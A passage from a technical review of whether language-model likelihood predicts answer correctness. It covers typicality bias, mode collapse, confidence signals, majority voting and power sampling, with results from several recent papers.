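The pairs in the main test were equal in correctness, but much of what makes a response helpful depends on other qualities. Predictable text may be clearer and better organised, and raters who preferred it for those reasons would not be biased. The estimate of α could therefore include some real quality as well as bias. Base likelihood predicts part of the reward whether or not it does.

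Substituting the biased reward into the tilted distribution gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

so a positive α sharpens the base distribution, much as a lower temperature does. If three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an exponent of 5 raises the first to 92%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues see this as one cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same output again and again. In one of their examples, a model that they asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one about a fork in the road every time.

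The strength of the sharpening in practice is less certain than the formula suggests. The formula uses a response's total log-probability, but the researchers estimated α from the average per token. For a response of *T* tokens, that makes the exponent 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. Typicality bias alone may therefore be too weak to explain severe mode collapse in long responses, though other training steps could contribute.

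The collapse doesn't always happen either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can also be more varied than the human text they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

As a remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the model for several responses at once, each with a stated probability. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time, so preference training had not erased the less common responses. The stated probabilities may not be the cause of the improvement, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request to list all the answers, or slightly worse.

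### What each stage of training aims at

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), an ICML position paper, argues that the successive stages of training have different target distributions. It distinguishes distribution estimation, where the goal is to reproduce the proportions in some data, from response prediction, where the goal is to give the single best response.

Pretraining trains a model to match the distribution of text that people write. Training on example responses uses the same loss, but people assembled those examples to be helpful, so the target distribution is different. Reward training scores one response at a time. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

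Suppose again that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that 75% of written reports of its tosses are of heads (the 75% is invented). A model that reproduces the reports should give heads a probability of 75%, while one that has to guess the next toss should always say heads, which means giving it 100%. Neither probability matches the coin's actual 60%. Written reports can be badly skewed because people write about what they find worth mentioning. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to say that a banana is yellow.

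They conclude that users who want the probability of an event should have the model state it in its answer rather than read it off the token probabilities. They call this second-order prediction. The argument is about which method makes sense in principle, and a stated number can still be wrong or describe the wrong thing. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, its average figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. That was a reasonable interpretation of the request, but it means that a stated probability can also measure how common something is in text.

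The position paper's argument also applies to correctness. No stage of training directly optimizes an answer's likelihood to match its chance of being right, so researchers have to measure how closely the two agree, separately for base and post-trained models.

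## How well likelihood predicts correct answers

Zenn and Geiping measured this agreement in 14 base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models answered up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams), MMLU (here anatomy, astronomy and abstract algebra) and IFEval (instructions about the form of an answer).

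They made the across-prompt and within-prompt comparisons and two more about decoding. One tests whether changing a method's settings makes answers both more likely and more often correct, and the other tests whether switching methods does. The eight methods include low-temperature sampling, beam search and best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the most likely one.

### Answers to different questions

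For each combination of model, benchmark and decoding method, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten groups of equal size. They computed the correlation, r, between the groups' average log-probability and their accuracy. In their example, the base version of Qwen3-8B, r was nearly perfect on MATH500 and positive but weaker on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. The decoding method made little difference to this pattern.

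IFEval was the exception. Base models had negative correlations, often large ones, while post-trained models had small positive ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen little text of people following instructions, or may not distinguish likely answers that follow the rules from likely answers that break them. For instance, if a prompt asks for a paragraph without commas, the most natural paragraph probably has some.

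Averaging over groups makes the link between likelihood and correctness look stronger than it is for single answers. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 41% in the least likely tenth of the answers to 59% in the most likely tenth. The correlation r across the ten groups can then be 1, even though a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 57% of the time. Zenn and Geiping also computed a rank correlation on single answers and found the same pattern across benchmarks, with less extreme values.

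Part of the link could come from length, because models tend to write more on harder problems and every extra token lowers the total log-probability. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used length alone to separate right answers from wrong ones on the same mathematics benchmark, and got an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for eight models. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores better than a random wrong one. However, Zenn and Geiping's rank correlations hardly changed when they used the average log-probability per token, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

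*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether that per-token average could be used in practice to flag wrong answers. Three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered nearly 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 short factual questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the average AUROC of three signals.

| Signal | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
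|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model whether it is confident | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The classifier learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question the models could answer, which barely helped on TriviaQA. Log-probability needs no training and did better on the factual questions. Nguyen attributes this to models giving high probability to the tokens of facts they have learned, but not to guesses.

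Nguyen also calculated what would happen if the small models passed their least likely MMLU-Pro answers to a stronger model. The small models averaged 35.8% alone, and the stronger model scored 78.7%. Passing on the least likely 40% of answers would give 55.8%, only about three percentage points more than the roughly 53% from passing on a random 40%.

### Why the link is stronger where models are accurate

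Zenn and Geiping found that r tended to be higher where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones across benchmarks, methods and models. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* reports a similar tendency in 15 chat models answering multiple-choice questions. The more accurate a model was, the better the probability of its top option predicted whether its answer was right. A model's accuracy was unrelated to how well calibrated its probabilities were.

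On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses account for some of this. Althoubi considers a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it gets a share *a* of the questions right and a guess succeeds with probability *c*, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the AUROC of any confidence signal is at most

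K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew. The second is half the share that were lucky guesses, since a lucky guess outscores a wrong answer half the time. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly, which limits AUROC to 0.735. At 80% accuracy, the limit would be 0.96.

Another likely cause is shared misconceptions, which can make a wrong answer more probable than the right one. They also affect open-ended questions and probably matter most where a model usually fails.

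Zenn and Geiping's figures do not separate these causes. Their results also cluster by benchmark, so other differences between the benchmarks could contribute to the trend. Whatever the cause, likelihood seems least reliable on the tasks that are hardest for a model, where a warning sign would be most useful.

### Answers to the same question

For the within-prompt comparison, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness for each question. These correlations centred on zero for every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. They tended to be higher for questions that the model answered correctly more often, but they varied widely.

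This test would make a weak link between likelihood and correctness hard to detect. With 32 answers, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 by chance alone. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 also rarely produces unlikely answers, so the test mostly compares likely answers with each other.

The test also leaves out most reasoning models. Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens and switched off the post-trained Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which the models write out long reasoning before answering. An appendix reports accuracy and length, but no correlations, for runs with thinking mode on. In those runs, the models often reached the token limit before answering, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks.

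Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on problems from the AIME mathematics contest and GPQA-Diamond. They measured certainty, meaning how strongly the model favours its top candidates for the next token, and averaged it over each answer. This differs from likelihood, which depends on the token the model wrote. In the table, the same-question column gives AUROC. The other column takes two questions with different success rates and gives the chance that the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average certainty.

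| Certainty measure | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |
| Negative entropy over the top 20 tokens | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Average surprisal of the top 20 tokens | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Log-probability gap between the 1st and 20th tokens | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The log-probability of the top token, the measure closest to likelihood, was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Negative entropy did about the same. The last two measures in the table did somewhat better, though results varied by model. For GPT-OSS-20B, no measure exceeded 0.53.

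The columns differ partly because they cover different questions. The same-question column can't include questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues dropped those questions from the other column too, the figure for the log-probability gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

Many studies pool all the answers to a benchmark, which hides how weakly likelihood separates correct from wrong answers to the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the correct answer scored higher on the log-probability gap than the wrong one in 80% of pairs drawn from two different questions, but in only 58% of same-question pairs. The pooled figure was still 80% because 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Nguyen's figures compare only answers to different questions, so they don't show whether log-probability can pick the best of several answers to one question.

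### Changing the settings or the method

Zenn and Geiping found that switching methods, like changing a method's settings, could make answers likelier without reliably making them more accurate. They compared each method, at its most accurate setting, with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25. None beat it reliably across the benchmarks. Many found likelier but less accurate answers, while methods that change the probabilities one token at a time often gave less likely but more accurate ones. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they are more positive about power sampling, which favours likely whole answers, but in the full results its advantage was clearest on MATH500.

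They also derive a formula that helps explain why a link between questions doesn't carry over to decoding. Suppose a method raises the probability of every whole answer to the power α and rescales the results to sum to one. As α grows, the model's accuracy on a question changes at the rate

d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, log p)

where the covariance is over the sharpened model's answers to that question. Accuracy therefore rises only if the correct answers to that question tend to be likelier than the wrong ones. Likelihood differences between questions have no effect, because the method never moves probability from one question to another.

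### Voting on the final answer

Self-consistency samples several answers to a question and returns the most common final answer. Each final answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability across all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. According to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), voting improves with more samples because correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

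Giving likelier answers more weight in the vote often did worse than plain majority voting in Zenn and Geiping's tests. They suggest that the weights are little better than noise, since likelihood has no consistent relation to correctness among answers to the same question.

Weighting votes by probability also counts probability twice, because likely texts already come up more often in the sample. In a plain vote, an answer's expected share is the sum of p(y), the probability of text y, over all the texts that reach that answer. Multiplying each vote by p(y) turns this into a sum of p(y)², which favours answers whose probability is concentrated in a few texts. Suppose 100 different solutions, each with a probability of 0.6%, reach the right number, and a single text with a probability of 10% reaches a wrong one. In a plain vote, the right number has an expected share of 60% and the wrong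 one 10%. With weights, the totals are 0.0036 and 0.01, so the wrong number wins.

Milder weights do less harm but seldom improve accuracy. Althoubi tried seven weighted voting rules, one based on log-probability, with eight sampled answers per question. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

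Zhou and colleagues give an example in which informative weights don't change the outcome of a vote. Four of five answers share the same wrong result and have a weight of 1 each, while the correct answer has a weight of 2. The weights rank the correct answer first, but the wrong result still wins by four to two.

Reasoning can make such shared mistakes more common. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, keeping the parameters the same. On all five benchmarks and for both model sizes, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But the models also made fewer mistakes with thinking on, which left fewer problems for shared mistakes to affect. On MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the accuracy still available for both reasoning and non-reasoning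 models.

### Where in the answer the signal lies

An average over the whole answer can hide a signal that is present in only one part. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for such a signal in the answers of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They measured its confidence at each token as the average surprisal of the 20 most probable tokens. A high value indicates high confidence, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very low probability and therefore high surprisal.

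They then trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers alone whether the final answer was right. On two mathematics benchmarks and a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU, 64-token stretches near the end of the reasoning generally predicted correctness better than earlier ones.

With 128 answers per question, weighting each vote by the network's score gave slightly higher accuracy than plain voting. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test had 300 questions, so each gain is about two more correct answers.

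Such a predictor can mix information about which questions a model usually gets right with information about which of several answers to one question is correct. Zhou and colleagues separated the two. The first 1,000 tokens predicted which questions the model would usually get right about as well as the full answer did, but a short opening revealed almost nothing about which answer to a question was correct. That signal was stronger near the end but still weak in the tokens of the final answer, where the log-probability gap had an average AUROC of 0.633.

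Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) predicted correctness on two reasoning benchmarks almost as well from the first few hundred tokens (AUROC 0.801) as from the full text (0.807). This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding, but the predictor may have been mainly detecting hard questions, and the opening would be enough for that.

Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in an answer to decide how many answers to draw, and certainty over the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. Compared with a plain vote among 256 answers, this reduced the number of generated tokens by 82% and raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. With all 256 answers, weighting alone raised accuracy to 79.7% and improved four of the five models.

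However, a high probability for the final answer is not always a good sign. Althoubi combined six confidence signals in one formula and fitted their weights to mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the final answer counted towards correctness with thinking off and against it with thinking on. A possible reason is that the reasoning has already largely determined the answer by then, so the probability measures how strongly it did so. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes. A negative weight means that a higher log-probability points towards error when the other five signals are held fixed, so log-probability could still be a weak positive sign when used alone.

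Average certainty also depends on the kind of text in the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than words in all five models. An answer with more equations can therefore have higher average certainty without being more likely to be right.

### A floor instead of a target

Likelihood may be more useful for discarding bad answers than for choosing the best one. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 1,500 mathematics, science and reasoning problems from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They labelled an answer correct if its log-probability (presumably per token) was above a threshold. The labels' accuracy rose quickly as the threshold increased to −2.5, changed little between −2.5 and −1, and fell above −1 because many correct answers were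 below the threshold.

Shi and colleagues conclude that likelihood should serve as a lower bound and not as something to maximise. However, the decline above −1 does not mean that the likeliest answers are worse, as an invented set of 100 answers shows:

| Log-probability per token | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2.5 | 20 | 2 |
| −2.5 to −1 | 40 | 24 |
| Above −1 | 40 | 32 |

A threshold of −2.5 classifies 74 of these answers correctly, but a threshold of −1 classifies only 66, because it rejects 24 correct answers in the middle group. The likeliest group still has the highest share of correct answers, so a user who needs only one answer might prefer it. A user who wants several different solutions to check would lose many correct ones by keeping only that group.

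A second test by Shi and colleagues deals with that case more directly. From 100 answers to each problem, they kept 25 and checked whether at least one was correct. When they kept the 25 most likely answers, this was true for 92% of problems. When they grouped the answers by meaning and kept the most likely from each group, it was true for up to 95%. In one problem they examined closely, 22 of the 100 answers were correct, and nine of the ten groups contained at least one correct answer. The most likely answer was correct in five of the ten groups, so likelihood still helped somewhat in choosing within a group.

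Their decoding method applies both ideas. It rejects partial answers whose adjusted probability falls too far below the greedy output's, and among the rest it balances probability against difference in meaning.

A low floor on the per-token average should also keep most answers that use unusual methods. In the earlier 200-token program example, choosing the rarer method lowered the average by only about 0.011, so a floor of −2.5 would almost never reject a program for that choice alone.

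## Whether favouring likely outputs improves reasoning

Zenn and Geiping found little consistent relation between likelihood and correctness among answers to the same question. Other researchers have nevertheless reported large gains in reasoning from methods that favour likely answers more strongly than ordinary sampling does. Most of these methods aim at the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole answer to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

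p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, so with α = 4 the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If only the first output is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 87%. If only the first output is wrong, accuracy falls from 50% to 13%.

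### Whole answers and single tokens

Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for what will follow. A temperature of 0.25, for example, raises each next-token probability to the fourth power. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6, and that A has one possible continuation while B has two equally likely ones.

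| Output | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only continuation | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| B and its first continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B and its second continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |

The output that starts with A is the most probable of the three, but sampling at a low temperature makes it the least probable because B is the more likely first token.

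Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the size of this difference. For two possible next tokens *a* and *b*, switching from low temperature to the power distribution multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by

exp[(α − 1)(H_b − H_a)]

where H_a and H_b are Rényi entropies of order α, which measure how spread out the continuations are after each token. In the example, H is 0 after A and log 2 after B, so the factor is 2³ = 8. The power distribution favours tokens after which the rest of the answer is predictable.

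This can greatly change how often a model uses a strategy, regardless of how well the strategy works. In an earlier example, 87% of answers used method A, spread evenly over 1,000 versions, and 8.9% used method B, spread evenly over 50. If the first token settles the method, a temperature of 0.25 cuts method B's share to about 0.01%. The power distribution with α = 4 raises it to about 47% (leaving aside answers that use neither method), because each version of B is twice as probable as each version of A. If A had 50 versions and B had 1,000, the power distribution would instead cut method B's share to about one in 70 million.

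### Which features become more common

When α increases slightly, the probability of an output *y* changes at the rate

p_α(y) × [log p(y) − average log p]

so outputs with above-average log-probability gain and the rest lose. Multiplying by any numerical feature *f* of an output and summing over all outputs gives

d(average f)/dα = Cov(f, log p)

with the average and the covariance taken over the outputs of the sharpened model. A feature therefore grows under sharpening exactly when it covaries positively with log-probability. Zenn and Geiping's formula for accuracy is the case where *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same rule applies to an answer's length, its language or its use of Welford's method.

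Tomihari and Sato tested the rule by giving a model's answers to mathematics problems artificial scores, some positively and some negatively correlated with likelihood. The gain in score from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between score and likelihood. As a control, they applied power sampling to a network with random weights, which made its outputs more likely but left its accuracy at zero.

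For right and wrong answers, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite the rule as

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

where P is the model's accuracy on the question and δ is the average log-probability of its correct answers minus that of its wrong ones. Sharpening has little effect when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. The gap δ also changes as α increases, at a rate equal to the variance of log-probability among correct answers minus the variance among wrong ones. For very large α, only the likeliest correct answer and the likeliest wrong answer matter.

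Sharpening can therefore improve accuracy at first and then reduce it as α increases. Suppose a question has two correct answers with a probability of 25% each, one wrong answer at 30% and twenty other wrong answers at 1% each. Accuracy is 50% without sharpening, 58% with α = 2, 49% with α = 4 and 32% with α = 8. Mild sharpening nearly eliminates the twenty unlikely wrong answers, but stronger sharpening shifts probability towards the most likely answer, which is wrong.

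### Matching reinforcement learning by sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares power sampling with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. Karan and Du applied power sampling to three models without further training, and used GRPO to train the same models on competition mathematics problems.

Exact power sampling would require a sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their sampler drafts an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it makes ten attempts to improve the draft so far. Each attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything after it and accepts the new draft with probability

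min{1, [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [g(old | new) / g(new | old)]}

where g(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new draft from the old one. The unknown sum cancels out of the first ratio, and the second corrects for drafts that are easy to propose. With enough attempts, this procedure produces samples from the power distribution. On the MATH500 mathematics benchmark it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

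The table shows the percentage of problems solved with α = 4 and a single final answer per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
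| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four percentage points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models, and it beat GRPO on HumanEval's programming tasks, which GRPO's training had not covered. Its largest lead there, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor measure of power sampling because GRPO had made that model worse at programming. On GPQA's science questions, power sampling trailed GRPO by 1.0 and 3.6 points for the Qwen models and led by 0.5 for Phi-3.5-mini.

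In every row, low temperature provides more than 60% of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding the improbable tokens that ordinary sampling sometimes picks, rather than from choosing better among sensible answers. This makes comparing power sampling with low temperature the better test of whether favouring likely whole answers helps. Power sampling scored higher in all six rows, by 3 to 15 points.

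Karan and Du got their best results on MATH500 with α = 4, though accuracy changed little for any α of 2 or more. They note that maximising likelihood outright would not necessarily be best. Power sampling's pass@k on MATH500 matched the original model's when k was large, so this much sharpening had not removed the less common correct solutions.

### Log-probability as a reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had already proposed a theory of how a model might improve by training on its own judgements. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the starting model. Ideal preference training multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Setting r = log p gives

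p × exp(log p / β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

which, after rescaling, is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A β of one third corresponds to the fourth power.

This training gives the model no new information. Huang and colleagues argue that the benefit is computational, because a model can easily calculate the likelihood of a given answer, but finding the most likely one can be extremely hard. Training can store the results of a compute-intensive search, so that the model later produces likely answers directly.

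The number of samples needed to find a model's likeliest answer depends on that answer's probability. If the probability is 1%, the answer appears about once in 100 samples. Long answers are usually far too improbable to find this way, so Huang and colleagues extend their results to answers that are nearly the likeliest. They prove theorems about when training can reach such answers, but they assume that these answers are also good, and test that assumption separately.

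In one study, choosing the most likely of 50 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 was more accurate than taking a single sample, for all seven general-purpose models on all six sets of questions. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one set of questions.

Correct answers also had higher log-probabilities overall than wrong ones in each combination, but this is weaker evidence than the results of choosing among 50 answers to the same question, because it pools answers to different questions.

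In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of samples increased. One cause was that a weak model's likelihoods predicted correctness poorly. Another was that GPT-3.5's most likely answers to grade-school mathematics problems were short and left out useful reasoning. Choosing answers by log-probability per token or by majority vote generally improved accuracy more than choosing by total log-probability.

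Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the most likely of 50 answers to each question. On competition mathematics, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy was 19% higher in relative terms than the original model's with greedy decoding, but on grade-school mathematics it was only 2% higher. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version of each model during training.

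### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

The success of power sampling does not necessarily mean that the power distribution is a good target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that practical samplers work by searching for likely answers and do not reach this distribution.

At high α, Karan and Du's sampler accepted almost any rewrite with a higher likelihood and then got stuck. Two drafts can differ by tens of units in log-probability. For a difference of 20, the target distribution favours the more likely draft by about 10¹⁷ to 1 even at α = 2, so raising α further hardly changes which rewrites the sampler accepts.

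They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that extends many partial answers at once, weights them and periodically replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. In a run with 64 partial answers, the weight had concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final answers came from only six openings.

Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with two simpler methods that aren't designed to match the power distribution. One generates several complete answers at low temperature and chooses the one with the highest likelihood per token. The other generates 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely so far and copies them. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent.

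| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Likeliest complete answer | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Repeated selection of likely partial answers | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |

Repeated selection recovered at least 80% of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature for every model. Choosing among complete answers matched Power-SMC for the instruction-trained Qwen model, but recovered about half the gain or less for the other two. Tomihari and Sato had found similar results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The most likely of four low-temperature answers was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a single power sample.

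These results change the explanation for power sampling's success on mathematics, but they still support using likelihood as a guide there, because the simpler methods also select likely answers. The evidence for science questions is weaker. On GPQA, repeated selection was less accurate than low temperature for all three models, by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Power-SMC gained less than a point over low temperature for both versions of Qwen2.5-7B and lost 1.4 points for Phi-3.5-mini. The accuracy tests did not include Karan and Du's original sampler, which had gained more over low temperature on GPQA, between 1.5 and 7.1 points.

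Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution itself by training models directly towards it, with log-probability as the reward. They started training from low-temperature sampling, so the models had to learn only how each token affects the predictability of the rest of the answer, which low temperature doesn't account for. For the instruction-trained Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried. For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on MATH500, a smaller gain than with Power-SMC, and did not improve on GPQA.

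The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs during this training, and the researchers could report no accuracy for it. Short outputs can dominate the power distribution, much as the empty translation was often the most probable one. Practical samplers avoid this collapse partly because they do not fully reach the power distribution, so some of their success depends on staying away from the most likely outputs.

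Training a model on the output of an imperfect sampler can still make the model more accurate. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on power samples for 500 mathematics problems, without checking whether the answers were right. The model's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling, and from 68.3% to 72.2% at a temperature of 0.25.

### More correct answers and worse votes

Sharpening can make a single sampled answer more likely to be right and still make a majority vote wrong. Suppose three different solutions, with a probability of 15% each, reach the correct number, and one text with a probability of 20% reaches a wrong number. Another 35 texts, with a probability of 1% each, all give different wrong numbers. With α = 4, the share of correct answers rises from 45% to 49%, but the share of the first wrong number rises from 20% to 51%. A vote among many samples would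 therefore switch from the correct number to the wrong one.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, report the same pattern in real models. In one setting, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct answer from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2.

They drew eight ordinary answers to each question and compared a vote that counted the answers equally with one that weighted each answer by p³. Ordinary sampling already draws each answer with probability p, so the weighted vote approximates a vote among samples from the power distribution with α = 4. The table gives scores in percent for olympiad-style mathematics (LiveAoPSBench) and university physics (PHYSICS).

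| Model and benchmark | One answer | Equal vote | Power-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B, mathematics | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Ministral-8B, mathematics | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| Nemotron-4B, physics | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, physics | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Ministral-8B, physics | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

The weighted vote did worse than the equal vote in all six cases, by up to 18.5 points. On a third benchmark, which tests programming, it did better for two of the three models. With only eight answers, the weighted vote often just picks the most likely one, because an answer whose log-probability is 5 higher than another's gets about three million times the weight.

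The weighted vote was still more accurate than a single answer for Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-8B, so likelihood probably helped identify the right answer, though less than agreement among the answers did. For Nemotron-4B, the weighted vote was less accurate than a single answer on both benchmarks, which suggests that the most likely answers were wrong more often than average. Answer length is a possible cause, because the weights depend on total log-probability and answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

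Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to using the same power for every question. For α close to 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sharpened distribution from the original is approximately

½(α − 1)² × Var(log p)

The same α therefore changes the distribution much more on questions where the answers' log-probabilities vary widely. The paper's remedy replaces each answer's log-probability with its rank among the answers to the same question, and stops increasing the weight once an answer is in the top quarter. This scored higher than an equal vote on five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and tied on one. The gains were at most 1.5 points, and the largest loss was 1.0 point. The remedy brought Nemotron-4B's mathematics score back up to 33.1%, still below its score with an equal vote.

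### A different power for each question

Xiao and colleagues tried to choose a suitable power, α, for each question. They first sampled answers to 20 MATH500 problems with α set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy on one problem was highest at α = 16, while on another it was already perfect at α = 2. Compared with using the best setting for each problem, average accuracy was 17 points lower with α = 4 for every problem and 13 points lower with α = 2. With only 16 answers per setting in each run, some settings would look best by luck, so these figures may overstate the gain from choosing the best power for each problem.

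The covariance rule would show whether to raise or lower α if the correct answers were known. Xiao and colleagues propose adaptive power sampling, which uses agreement among sampled answers as a substitute for correctness. The method starts with α = 4 and draws four answers. If answers that agree with more of the others tend to be more likely, it raises α for the next batch, and if they tend to be less likely, it lowers α. It draws up to 12 answers and takes a majority vote among those sampled with the final α.

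With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler. The scores were 62.8% and 57.3% on HumanEval, and 42.9% and 38.9% on GPQA. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting the power, because the adaptive method could vote among several answers, while Karan and Du's sampler produced only one. A fairer test would let both methods vote among 12 answers.

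The method also depends on agreement among sampled answers being a good substitute for correctness. If most of the answers share a misconception and are also the most likely, the method will raise α and make that mistake even more common.

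## Rare correct solutions in reinforcement learning

Sharpening a model without rewards can strengthen a mistake that many of its answers share. Reinforcement learning with a verifier largely avoids this because it rewards only answers that pass an independent check, and it rewards a rare correct answer as much as a common one. Training may still fail to make the rare answer more likely, either because the model never produces it or because the updates favour answers that were already likely.

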